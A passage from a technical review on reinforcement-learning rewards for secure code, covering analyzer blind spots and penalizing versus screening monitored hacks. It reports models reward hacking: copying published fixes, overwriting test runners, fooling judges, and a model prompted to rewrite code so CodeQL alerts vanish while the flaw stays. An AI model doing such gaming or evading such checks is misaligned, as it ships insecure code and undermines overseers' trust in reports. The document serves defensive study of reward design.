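When a flaw falls in an analyzer's blind spot, the tool reports the program as clean and leaves no trace of the flaw, unlike a suppression comment, which a text search can find. A single scan misses the defect once, but training rewards the model every time it writes such a program, so updates can make the overlooked flaw more common along with safe code. In the earlier example of 100 filtered programs, the share with undetected flaws rose from 5% to 12.5%.

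The long-run damage depends on whether the misses are random. Suppose half of a model's programs for a task are flawed, and the analyzer misses a tenth of those. If the misses were random, each round of filtering would cut the ratio of flawed to safe programs to a tenth of its previous value. But a static analyzer gives the same code the same verdict every time, so its misses follow the way the code is written. Suppose it always catches the common style of flaw and always misses a rarer style, which makes up a tenth of the flawed programs:

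| | Flawed, if misses are random | Flawed, if misses follow style | Miss rate, if misses follow style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| After one round | 9.1% | 9.1% | 100% |
| After two rounds | 1.0% | 9.1% | 100% |

The results are identical after one round. After that, if the analyzer's misses depend on coding style, filtering removes nothing, because the analyzer passes every flawed program that remains.

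### Flaws with nothing to match

Some flaws consist of something the programmer left out. This function deletes an invoice:

```python
def delete_invoice(db, user, invoice_id):
    db.execute("DELETE FROM invoices WHERE id = ?", (invoice_id,))
```

The query is parameterized, so a taint analyzer correctly finds no injection. But the function never checks that the invoice belongs to the user, so anyone who can call it can delete other people's invoices. The code contains no dangerous pattern for a rule to match. A rule could require an ownership check before every deletion, but someone would have to specify which records have owners and how this application checks ownership. Generic checks were supposed to make that kind of program-specific specification unnecessary.

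Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, measured how much analyzers miss when many flaws are of this kind. They had 12 models write programs for 899 tasks, mostly in Python, with functional and security tests for each task. They scanned the working programs with four analyzers, including Bandit and Semgrep, and counted only findings of the type each task was designed to test. The analyzers flagged 15% of the programs that failed a security test and 12% of those that passed. Rahman and colleagues attributed the low detection rate largely to omissions, such as hashing a password without a salt (random data that makes identical passwords produce different hashes).

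A reward for a clean scan would therefore go to 88% of the secure programs and 85% of the insecure ones. The gap in expected reward is 0.03, compared with 1 for a perfect check. Comparing programs for the same task, as GRPO does, helped little. Each comparison used up to six working programs from one model, with at least one secure and one insecure. Picking the program with the fewest findings gave a secure one 55.7% of the time, compared with 54.0% for a random pick.

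These figures may somewhat understate how well analyzers perform, because some of the security tests enforce limits that are not in the task description, and CodeQL was not among the tools.

The same flaw also tends to recur across a model's samples. For 86% of the insecure working programs, the model's other samples for that task at the same randomness setting were insecure too. If an analyzer misses the flaw in every program in a GRPO group, the group provides no training signal, and the flaw persists without becoming more common. Training reinforces the missed flaw when another program in the group fails, for instance because it has a flaw the tool does catch.

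### Incomplete models of library code

Taint analyzers can also miss flaws they have rules for. They usually rely on hand-written summaries of which inputs to a library function can affect which outputs, rather than analyzing the library's code. If a summary is missing, or covers only some outputs or some ways of calling the function, the analyzer stops following the data there, even though the data still reaches the dangerous operation when the program runs.

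Cao, Ding and Xu (2026), in *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, tested how easily ordinary-looking code falls into these gaps. They started with 172 flows (routes from untrusted input to a dangerous operation) that CodeQL reports in real JavaScript packages. For each flow, Claude Opus 4.7 made three independent attempts to rewrite one function so that the flaw remained, the alert disappeared, and the change looked like routine maintenance. It had CodeQL's alert but not the tool's summaries.

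For 26.2% of the flows, at least one of the three rewrites removed the alert but left the flaw. Of the individual rewrites, 13.6% did so, changing a median of three lines. One researcher checked every valid rewrite by hand, and a second rechecked all the successful ones. They traced the data through the code but did not build exploits.

In 64 of the 70 successful rewrites, CodeQL lost track of the data inside a library function because its existing summary of that function was incomplete. ODGen, a second taint analyzer with a different design, missed 74% of the 43 rewrites that Cao and colleagues could test on it. It also missed 24% of the rewrites that CodeQL still caught, so some of its misses have other causes.

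As a control, the same model refactored the same functions for readability without seeing the alert. None of the 516 attempts removed the CodeQL alert, although they changed more code (a median of 14 lines).

The study prompted a model to silence the alert and involved no training, so it shows that the blind spots exist but not that a reward would lead a model to them. The control had a 95% upper bound of 0.7% per rewrite, which suggests that a model rarely finds them by accident. But a training run may sample hundreds of thousands of programs, so even a rate of 0.1% would produce hundreds of examples to reward. The risk is probably greater for agents that read the analyzer's report and edit the code until the report is clean, since they have the same information as the model that succeeded in the study.

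The study also began with flaws that CodeQL reports, so it excluded any that CodeQL misses. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which the three best analyzers together found only 57.6% of the known vulnerabilities in the same collection of packages. A model that already writes code with vulnerabilities like the 42.4% they missed can be rewarded for it without first discovering how to evade the analyzers.

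### Static verdicts and working exploits

Running an attack gives an independent check on an analyzer's verdict. Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Pressure*, trained one model to hide known types of weakness in changes to real web applications and another to find them. Their system builds each changed application in a container and attacks it. For 600 changes, they compared the outcome with the verdict of a static analyzer:

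| | Exploit works | No exploit works |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzer reports a vulnerability | 390 | 35 |
| Analyzer reports nothing | 19 | 156 |

The analyzer and the attack agreed on 91% of the changes. The analyzer missed 19 of the 409 exploitable changes (4.6%) and flagged 35 of the 191 that the attack could not exploit (18.3%).

Suppose a developer used these verdicts to reward secure code. A reward for clean scans would go to 175 changes, of which 19 (10.9%) are exploitable, and would miss 35 changes that withstood the attack. A reward based on the attack itself would go to all 191 changes that withstood it and none of the 409 that didn't. The 10.9% is high because about two-thirds of these changes were exploitable by design. If only a tenth were, the same error rates would mean that 0.6% of the changes rewarded for a clean scan were exploitable.

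Pahwa and colleagues considered the opposite reward, which rewards the attacking model for planting a weakness. Relying on the static analyzer's verdict would have rewarded the model for 35 weaknesses that no attack could trigger, but not for 19 real ones, so they kept the analyzer out of the reward.

The miss rate of 4.6% is far below the 85% implied by *SPLASH*. A likely reason is how Pahwa and colleagues chose where to plant weaknesses. They found many of the places by searching the code for dangerous calls, using the same list as the analyzer, which favours flaws that it can recognise. A second set of applications included missing authorization checks and other broken business rules. These have no dangerous call to search for, so a language model had to propose all 78 of the places used.

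The attacks are limited too, because each can find only the type of weakness it was written for. The analyzer played no part in the reward, so the attacking model was not rewarded for evading it. The 4.6% is therefore a miss rate before any training against the tool, and is weak evidence of the rate afterwards.

### What theory predicts

Cai, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe an imperfect check by two numbers. One is ρ₀, the chance that a bad output passes, and the other is ρ₁, the chance that a good output fails. The average reward is then ρ₀ for bad outputs and 1 − ρ₁ for good ones, a difference of

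J = 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁

One of Cai and colleagues' two corrections removes the bias by replacing the reward r with (r − ρ₀)/J. Under their model, the corrected reward averages 1 for good outputs and 0 for bad ones. With Pahwa and colleagues' error rates, J is about 0.77, so a pass would count as 1.24 and a failure as −0.06.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyze how J affects GRPO. When J is positive, the share of bad outputs shrinks towards zero and reward errors only slow training. When it is negative, bad outputs take over. The outcome also reversed at zero in their experiments on Python tasks with artificially flipped rewards. In practice, errors may do more than slow training. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, small Qwen models learned school mathematics from noisy rewards, and much more computation did not close the resulting accuracy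 gap.

These predictions assume that errors depend only on whether an output is good or bad. A blind spot violates that assumption because the flawed programs in it always pass. Cai and colleagues' correction gives every passing program a value of 1.24, so it can't distinguish flawed programs that pass from safe ones.

In Rad and colleagues' equations, a flawed style that always passes would behave exactly like a correct one. The equations also imply that the passing style that was most common at the start eventually replaces the others. Suppose a model uses three safe styles 15% of the time each and one flawed style, which the analyzer always misses, 20% of the time. The flawed style would take over, even though safe code was more than twice as common at the start. With a KL penalty, the earlier reweighting formula would instead keep the ratio of safe to flawed code fixed.

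In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested errors in the reward check that a model can learn to trigger. They name static analyzers as a likely source of such errors, but used arithmetic problems to control the errors exactly. In some runs, the check accepted any answer containing a chosen word.

When a faulty check rewarded the word "Certainly", the model began its answers with it, still reasoned mostly correctly, and stopped improving too early. When the check rewarded "python", the model learned to write code, pretend to run it and make up the output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports a final accuracy of 0.6% in the "python" case, compared with 85.6% with an accurate check. Random errors in the check at moderate rates mostly just delayed learning.

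A low error rate at the start did not guarantee a good outcome. In another experiment, the check accepted answers close to the right one. When Egashira and colleagues narrowed this to answers that were slightly too high, or only to ones slightly too low, fewer wrong answers passed at first, but the trained models did worse. Phrases that were rare at first and tended to come with wrong answers usually faded away even though they were rewarded. By analogy, a blind spot is most dangerous if the model already produces the missed defect fairly often, or if code with that defect also scores well on the rest of the reward.

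Looking across the wider literature, Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude that the harm from an error depends more on whether the model can reproduce it than on how often it occurs. They also report that one of Cai and colleagues' corrections failed when the wrong labels were correlated with the model's own mistakes, even when it was given the true error rates.

### Whether training finds the gaps

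The clearest sign of drift would be a model that keeps improving on its training analyzer while an independent check shows no gain. Le and colleagues' runs with REAL's detector, described earlier, come close to showing this, but the joint rate could have fallen because of broken code as well as missed flaws.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran a more controlled comparison, but with unit tests instead of an analyzer. The original tests for a set of Python exercises, about three per task, let some wrong programs through. Zhang trained one copy of each model with those tests as the reward and another with a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Everything else was the same. The models came from three families and had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

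In the main family, the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, and almost half of the wrongly accepted programs had real bugs. Yet after 400 steps, the two versions differed by only 0.2 points on held-out tasks. Wrongly accepted programs did not become more common in any family during training. The untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs, so training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching new ones.

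This is good evidence that imperfect checks don't always lead to drift, at least for small models and short runs. It may not carry over to security analyzers. Wrong programs that pass a few unit tests are often failed attempts at the right answer, so a model writes fewer of them as it gets better at programming. But a model can get better at programming and still leave out an authorization check if its reward doesn't measure that.

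The outcome can be much worse with other tests. In one set of ten runs reported in *hacktrace* (2026), seven ended with pass rates of at least 90% on the tests visible during training but under 2% on the full set. Two others fell to zero on both. Whether the two pass rates diverge evidently depends on what incorrect code a check accepts and how easily the model can produce it.

### Adding analyzers or holding one back

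One remedy is to require a clean result from several analyzers, which helps when they miss different defects. Cao and colleagues tested this with CodeQL, ODGen and njsscan, a scanner that matches patterns without following data. Of the 30 silencing rewrites they could test on all three tools, 16 (53%) went undetected by every one. The sample is small and consists mostly of one type of flaw, but it shows that adding two more analyzers can still leave about half of such rewrites undetected.

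Each extra analyzer also adds false alarms, which deny reward to more programs that are safe, and none of them helps with an omission that no tool has a rule for. A learned detector can cover more kinds of flaw. Wu and colleagues built training tasks for theirs around 24 types of flaw in five languages. But a learned detector also misses flaws, and its misses are harder to predict from a list of rules.

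Another option is to keep one analyzer out of training and use it only as a test, which REAL's evaluation did not do. Among programs that pass the training analyzer, developers would track the share that the held-out analyzer flags. In the example at the start of this section, where misses depend on coding style, the share of passing programs that are flawed is 9.1% before filtering and remains 9.1% afterward. If a held-out analyzer caught all of these flawed programs, the share it flagged would also stay at 9.1%. An increase would mean that the model was moving further into the training analyzer's blind spot. Developers should compare the shares task by task, since a change in which tasks produce passing programs can also shift the overall share.

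PurpCode is a reassuring example because training on CodeGuru's verdicts also raised its score on a CodeQL benchmark. But testing with a second analyzer can't reveal flaws that both analyzers miss, and the overlap between CodeQL and ODGen suggests there may be many. So although a widening gap between the two analyzers' results is a strong warning, a steady gap proves little. The test also loses its value if developers use the held-out analyzer to choose between versions of the model, because they are then optimizing for that tool too.

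Execution is the strongest of these checks, because a working attack proves the flaw is real however the code is written. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a trusted measure alongside the training reward, and measuring the check's error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. The trusted check doesn't have to score every program. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using an accurate check at every tenth step was enough to overcome most of the stalling. Preventing collapse required an accurate check at every second step, and in most cases the model still produced the pattern that fooled the faulty check.

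Tests have blind spots as well, and stronger models find more of them. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with tests. Claude Sonnet 4 looked for patches that passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct fix, and found one for 22.4% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 57.8%. These models were also prompted to look for gaps rather than led to them by training, and the tests concerned function rather than security. Still, a test suite that seems adequate for one generation of models may not be for the next.

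Attacks also take more work to prepare than scans. Someone has to write an attack for each type of flaw and get the application running so that the attack can reach it. For the invoice function, that means creating two users and an invoice, and knowing that the second user shouldn't be able to delete the invoice.

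## Combining a safety check with a measure of function

Even a safety check that caught every safety error would pass an empty function, so a reward also needs to measure whether the program does its task, usually with unit tests. Developers then have to combine the two scores into one, and the rule they choose affects which imperfect programs training reinforces.

### Four outputs and three rules

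Suppose a model gives four answers to the database task: the parameterized query, the spliced query, the empty function, and a safe query that passes only half the unit tests. Let f be the share of tests a program passes, and let s be 1 if the safety check reports nothing and 0 otherwise. The reward could be the average, (f + s)/2, or the product, f × s. It could also be a gate, which gives f/2 and adds s/2 only if the program passes every test. The numbers in brackets are the GRPO advantages.

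| Output | f | s | Average | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and safe | 1 | 1 | 1 (+1.51) | 1 (+1.51) | 1 (+1.52) |
| Correct but unsafe | 1 | 0 | 0.5 (−0.90) | 0 (−0.90) | 0.5 (+0.17) |
| Empty | 0 | 1 | 0.5 (−0.90) | 0 (−0.90) | 0 (−1.18) |
| Partly correct but safe | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 (+0.30) | 0.5 (+0.30) | 0.25 (−0.51) |

The average gives the empty function 0.5, the same score as the correct but unsafe program. The product gives both zero, but this makes no difference to training in this group because GRPO responds only to the relative spacing of the rewards, which is the same under both rules. The gate ranks the empty function last, but it also ranks the injectable query above the half-finished safe one.

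All three rules give the highest score to the correct and safe program, so the choice matters most on tasks where the model can't yet write one. Here are four attempts at such a task:

| Output | Average | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.5 (+1.51) | 0 (0) | 0 (−0.58) |
| Half the tests passed, flagged | 0.25 (+0.30) | 0 (0) | 0.25 (+1.73) |
| Wrong and flagged | 0 (−0.90) | 0 (0) | 0 (−0.58) |
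| Wrong and flagged | 0 (−0.90) | 0 (0) | 0 (−0.58) |

The average now trains the model to write empty functions. The product gives it no training signal, which is a serious drawback early in training, when many groups look like this. The gate rewards the program that made progress despite its flaw. The model therefore learns safety later and can settle into an unsafe habit in the meantime, as REAL's models did on SafeSQL when the reward used only unit tests.

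These scores also hold only if the empty function fails every test. If one of four tests looks up a user who doesn't exist and expects `None`, the empty function passes that test. Its reward is then 0.625 under the average, 0.25 under the product and 0.125 under the gate.

Direct comparisons of the three rules on one model are hard to find, so the arguments for each rely mainly on arithmetic like this. The best-documented experiments use an average.

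### REAL's weighted average

Yao and colleagues define REAL's reward as

r = α·s + (1 − α)·f

where s is the detector's verdict, f is the share of unit tests passed, and α sets the balance between them. A program that doesn't run gets −1 instead.

The −1 penalty discourages broken code, but it also makes an empty function safer than a real attempt. With equal weights, an empty function that runs scores 0.5. If a real attempt either earns the full reward of 1 or crashes and scores −1, its expected reward is higher than 0.5 only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time.

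REAL's models passed far more unit tests after training than before, so they did not end up writing mainly empty functions. The table compares these models with others trained to imitate the benchmarks' reference solutions, which are meant to be safe or, for APPS+, maintainable. The figures are percentages of test tasks.

| Benchmark | Size | Works: imitation | REAL | Clean: imitation | REAL | Both: imitation | REAL |
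|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecCodePLT+ | 0.5B | 87.2 | 58.5 | 50.6 | 79.9 | 45.7 | 39.6 |
| | 3B | 89.0 | 73.8 | 50.6 | 84.8 | 45.7 | 60.4 |
| | 7B | 86.6 | 75.6 | 51.2 | 82.9 | 46.3 | 61.6 |
| SafeSQL | 0.5B | 57.6 | 76.5 | 87.1 | 89.4 | 55.3 | 69.4 |
| | 3B | 75.3 | 84.7 | 91.8 | 100.0 | 68.2 | 84.7 |
| | 7B | 81.2 | 85.9 | 89.4 | 100.0 | 72.9 | 85.9 |
| APPS+ | 0.5B | 22.7 | 30.6 | 74.8 | 95.6 | 18.9 | 29.1 |
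| | 3B | 45.9 | 55.5 | 81.9 | 92.7 | 40.5 | 52.4 |
| | 7B | 52.6 | 66.7 | 86.9 | 92.3 | 46.6 | 62.0 |

REAL has the higher joint rate in eight of the nine cases. For the 7B model on SecCodePLT+, REAL's joint rate is 61.59%, compared with 46.34% for imitation. The exception is the smallest model on SecCodePLT+, and Yao and colleagues attribute this result to the model's limited capacity.

The SecCodePLT+ result is less convincing than it looks. The imitating models wrote more working code at every size, so REAL's advantage comes entirely from the detector's results, and the same detector set REAL's reward. The detector passed about 51% of the imitating models' programs at all three sizes. If those models had failed to learn to write safe code, the share would probably have varied with size. A constant share suggests that the detector flags many programs written in the style of the reference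 solutions, which count as safe in the benchmark.

The results on the other two benchmarks are stronger because REAL also produced more working code there. On APPS+, imitation lowered the 7B model's share of solved tasks from 59.0% to 52.6%, while REAL raised it to 66.7%.

The 7B model solved nearly as many tasks when the reward included the safety check as when it was trained on unit tests alone. It solved four fewer of the 164 tasks on SecCodePLT+, one fewer of the 85 on SafeSQL, and the same number of the 519 on APPS+. The drop on SecCodePLT+ was much larger for the smallest model, which solved 24 fewer tasks.

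On SafeSQL, the model learned safety before correctness. This makes sense because the same repair works for almost every query, while the right logic differs from task to task. Once every program for a task is clean, the safety term no longer affects how they rank, and no program that runs scores lower than the empty function. The tie between the empty function and the unsafe one is therefore mainly a problem early in training. If the model starts writing flagged programs again, the safety term will again affect the ranking.

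### Partial credit

Sijwali and Saha use a 60/40 average of function and security, in which a program can earn partial credit for function. They had found that about 60% of failed programs printed a wrong answer and about 25% printed nothing, often because the program computed a result but had no code to print it. A reward for passing tests gives such a program the same score as one with a syntax error.

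| Stage reached | Function score |
|---|---|
| Not valid Python | 0 |
| Valid Python | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints something | 0.6 |
| Passes k of T tests | 0.6 + 0.4 × k/T |

Like CodeRL's four-level scale, this helps when nearly every program fails, but it also favours trivial programs. A program that only prints 0 and fails every test gets a total of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76, more than the 0.6 that a correct program with a security score of 0 gets.

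The experiment was too small to show which effect is stronger. The version trained longest wrote valid Python for 12 of 20 tasks, compared with 9 before reinforcement learning, and passed at least one test on a single task.

### SecCoderX: resemblance instead of tests

Wu and colleagues wanted to train on 24,000 tasks that had no unit tests. Their method, SecCoderX, assumes that the model's original answer mostly does what the task asks, and rewards new answers that are safe and still resemble it. For each task, the original model first writes a reference answer with no randomness. Training then scores each new program with

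r = F + V + L + V × L × (1 + T)

- F is 1 if the answer puts its code in a marked block, and 0 otherwise.
- V is 2 if the vulnerability detector calls the program safe, and 0 otherwise.
- L depends on the number of lines. It is 1 if the program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the reference, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 outside those limits.
- T measures from 0 to 1 how closely the program's syntax tree matches the reference's, ignoring the names of variables and functions.

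The limits let code grow more than it can shrink because most security fixes add code, such as an extra condition. The last part of the formula multiplies safety by resemblance, so the model gets a high reward only when both are high. The table applies the formula to a ten-line reference that splices user input into a query, using invented values for T.

| Output | V | L | T | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
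| Reference, unchanged | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Repaired, same length | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 7.8 |
| Repaired, same length, but queries the wrong table | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 7.8 |
| Empty | 2 | −2 | 0 | −3 |
| Repaired, with six extra lines | 2 | −2 | 0.6 | −5.4 |

The formula rejects the empty program without running a test, but it uses resemblance to the reference as a proxy for function. The third row shows that a program can keep the reference's length and structure and still do the wrong thing.

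Rewarding resemblance can also preserve the reference's bugs. On security tasks, the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had an average function score of 57%, so many references must have been faulty. Fixing a bug often changes the code's structure, which lowers T and therefore the reward. RLCF's discriminator also rewarded resemblance, but to human-written code.

As the last row shows, V multiplies a negative number when a program is too long, so a safe version scores lower than an unsafe version of the same length, which would get −1. This matters most for short functions. The invoice function from the previous section has two lines, and an ownership check would at least double its length, so the repaired function would score below the original even if the detector recognised the missing check.

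Despite these weaknesses, SecCoderX harmed function much less than the filtering and preference methods that Wu and colleagues compared it with. The figures are percentages before and after training. The first three columns average two benchmarks, and the last two cover only CWEval, which tests programs by running them.

| Model | Safe | Function | Safe and working | Function (CWEval) | Safe and working (CWEval) |
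|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 44.0 → 49.0 | 39.4 → 41.8 | 20.0 → 21.9 | 42.5 → 44.9 | 19.0 → 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 47.6 → 55.4 | 52.4 → 51.0 | 28.4 → 31.9 | 59.1 → 56.5 | 30.4 → 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 47.6 → 54.0 | 57.3 → 56.3 | 32.5 → 35.8 | 60.2 → 56.1 | 32.9 → 34.3 |

On average, function rose or fell by at most 2.4 points, whereas SafeCoder and ProSec lowered it by 8 to 29 points. Scores on HumanEval+ rose by two to three points for all three models. On CWEval, however, both Qwen models lost some function, and the share of code that was both safe and working rose for only two of the three models. The averages look better because they include CyberSecEval, where a language model judged whether the code worked.

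In the ablation of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's reward described earlier, removing the syntax-tree term lowered the function score by 5.55 points but raised the combined measure of safe and working code by 0.54. The function score counts all working code and the combined measure counts only the safe part, so the difference between them is the share of working but unsafe code. That share fell from 20.5 to 14.4 points. The syntax-tree term had therefore mostly been preserving working but unsafe code.

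The rise of 0.54 is probably noise, because removing the format term raised the combined measure by 0.61. That removal should hardly matter, since these models already format their answers correctly.

### Executed attacks instead of verdicts

An analyzer or a trained detector gives an opinion about code that it hasn't run. Some work from 2026 replaces that opinion with a counterexample found by running the program. The method of Le and colleagues, FALCON, which did better than REAL's detector as a reward in the runs described earlier, works in four steps:

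1. A language model writes short scripts, called probes, that call the program with hostile inputs. The probes don't state what the correct result would be.
2. An automatic check discards probes that replace the function under attack or perform the dangerous operation themselves. In tests on whole projects, it discarded 11.4% of them.
3. The system runs the remaining probes in an isolated environment and records what happens, including outputs, errors and attempted system commands.
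4. Fixed rules search the record for a crash or for one of 21 signs of a successful attack, such as the hostile input appearing in a system command.

When the system is used to repair code, a language model judges any record that the rules can't settle. Le and colleagues left this judge out of the training reward, where the security score is 0 if a rule finds a violation and 1 otherwise, even if no probe produced any evidence. They preferred missing some flaws to repeatedly penalizing correct code, which could make the model overly defensive.

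An empty function therefore still gets full marks for security and a total reward of 0.5, the same as with an analyzer.

The evidence about safety is much better, though. On CWEval's security tests, the fixed rules were right 97.5% of the time and CodeQL 56.7%. CodeQL caught a third of the insecure cases and wrongly flagged 18% of the secure ones. GPT-5.2 was right 88.0% of the time when it judged execution records, but only 61.2% when it judged source code. The comparison favours execution because the benchmark supplied the attacks, whereas in real use the probes have to find the flaw first.

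In a separate experiment that included that step, GPT-5.4 mini wrote solutions to CWEval's 119 tasks and revised them over up to five rounds, using one of four kinds of feedback. For each kind of feedback, the table shows the percentage-point change in the share of programs that the feedback rated secure and in the share that passed the benchmark's hidden tests of function and security.

| Feedback | Rated secure | Passed hidden tests |
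|---|---|---|
| Executed attacks, with fixed rules and a judge | +33.3 | +25.2 |
| CodeQL | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| Language model reading the code | +16.0 | 0.0 |
| Language model writing security tests with expected results | +11.8 | −1.7 |

The last row shows that running the code is not enough. In that version a language model also decided what the correct output should be, and its mistakes seem to have cancelled out any benefit.

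Combining security scores in training also gave mixed results. Averaging REAL's detector with SecCodePRM, the learned security scorer, produced joint rates of 38.0% at 3B and 56.9% at 7B, no better than the detector alone. When Le and colleagues averaged executed attacks with either score, the joint rates were 52.0% to 57.3% at 3B and 70.9% to 77.3% at 7B, up from 49.3% and 68.7% with executed attacks alone. Two scores computed without running the code may share too many errors for averaging to help, while execution provides evidence that neither score includes.

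The gains are smaller on realistic projects. On 186 tasks that required changes to existing Python projects, feedback from executed attacks raised the share of GPT-5.4's solutions that met the security standard from 20.3% to 25.3%. The share that met the functional standard rose from 68.8% to 71.0%.

Le and colleagues saved computation by writing one set of attack probes for each training task, based on the untrained model's answers, and reusing it throughout training. They warn that a model could learn to resist only those probes, which would create a blind spot like an analyzer's.

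### Rewards that need updating

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team argues that no single reward is enough for coding agents, and that any fixed reward stops working as the model improves. The team wants a reward to be scalable, faithful to what the user wants, and robust to exploitation by the model. In its view, most existing rewards have only two of these properties. Unit tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover little of what users want. Language-model judges are scalable and cover more, but a strong model can exploit them. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust but too expensive for training.

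The team's main evidence comes from agents that fix reported bugs in real projects, with the projects' tests as the reward. The team had removed later changes from the project histories so that the agents couldn't find the official fix there, but some agents looked for it elsewhere. About 4% of training runs retrieved all or part of a published solution, and 72% of those passed the tests, compared with 60% of all runs. A safety check would not detect this copying, because a copied fix can be safe.

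The team added a monitor that examines everything an agent does and penalizes suspicious steps, such as opening the web page with the original fix. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent looks for new tricks, and the team adds them to the monitor's list. The table shows the average results on three benchmarks:

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no suspicious steps | 40.2% | 60.5% |
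| Passed the tests, with suspicious steps | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests, total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The monitored model passes fewer tests than the other models, but most of their extra passes involved a shortcut. The "no suspicious steps" row has the same weakness as REAL's security score, because the same monitor is used to set the penalty and to measure the result. A trick that isn't on the monitor's list counts as honest work, although the regular reviews reduce that risk.

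The team found a similar problem with web pages, where unit tests can't assess appearance. Judges that worked from code and screenshots led models to write longer and longer code. A judge that clicked through the page in a browser did not have this effect, because it scored how the page behaved.

These results support the advice to keep checking and updating a reward during training, but they don't establish the Qwen team's stronger claim that models will inevitably exploit any imperfect reward. In the earlier comparison of weak and thorough unit tests, 400 steps of training on the weak tests did not make wrongly accepted programs more common. Those models were small, however, and the team's argument is about what happens as models become more capable.

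### Penalizing suspected hacks or discarding them

A monitor can affect training in two ways. A *penalty* lowers the reward of each output that the monitor flags. *Screening* discards flagged outputs, so they do not affect the update. The choice matters most when the monitor makes mistakes.

Suppose a model writes eight programs for a task. Three are honest solutions, three are honest failures, and two are hacks that fool the tests. The monitor catches one hack, misses the other and wrongly flags one of the solutions. Passing the tests earns 1 and the penalty is also 1. The GRPO advantages are:

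| Program | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Two solutions, not flagged | +1.29 each | +1.00 each |
| One solution, wrongly flagged | −0.77 | discarded |
| Three failures | −0.77 each | −1.00 each |
| One hack, caught | −0.77 | discarded |
| One hack, missed | +1.29 | +1.00 |

With the penalty, the advantages of the two hacks total +0.52, compared with +1.00 under screening, so training reinforces hacking about half as much. But the penalty also discourages a correct solution that screening ignores.

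The experiments in *Steering RL Training* showed the same trade-off. Screening let a little hacking through even with a perfect monitor. The model could cheat by overwriting the function that ran its tests. It also tried this in programs that didn't count as hacks. The monitor never removed those programs, and these attempts became more common.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, the same researchers (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) repeated the work with ten runs per setting. Their rewards show why a penalty can fail even with a fairly accurate monitor. A program earned 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for being valid Python, and lost 3 if the monitor flagged it. If the monitor is right 90% of the time, a hack earns an average of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8. An honest attempt at a problem the model can't solve earns an average of only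 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.2, because of false alarms. This may help explain why easier training problems reduced hacking. Without a monitor, all the runs on hard problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% on easier ones.

A larger penalty would stop hacking from raising the model's reward, but it would also take more reward away from responses flagged by mistake and increase the incentive to fool the monitor. With one of the strongest penalties, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers.

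Wong and colleagues also found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted its usefulness. Monitors with random errors worked at least as well as realistic ones of equal or higher accuracy, because a model can't learn to exploit random errors. Against a language-model judge, the share of hacks that came with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the judge was slightly more likely to miss those hacks.

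They recommend screening when the monitor reads the model's internal activations, because penalties taught the model to change those activations. Screening brought no benefit when the monitor was a language-model judge, but using a more capable judge helped. No method fully prevented hacking without reducing performance.

Neither study involved safety checks, but the same reasoning should apply to suppressions. A penalty suits `type: ignore` comments because a text search finds them reliably. Type casts are harder to judge. Penalizing every cast a monitor flags could teach the model to avoid necessary ones, while with screening, any evasions it misses would still earn full reward.
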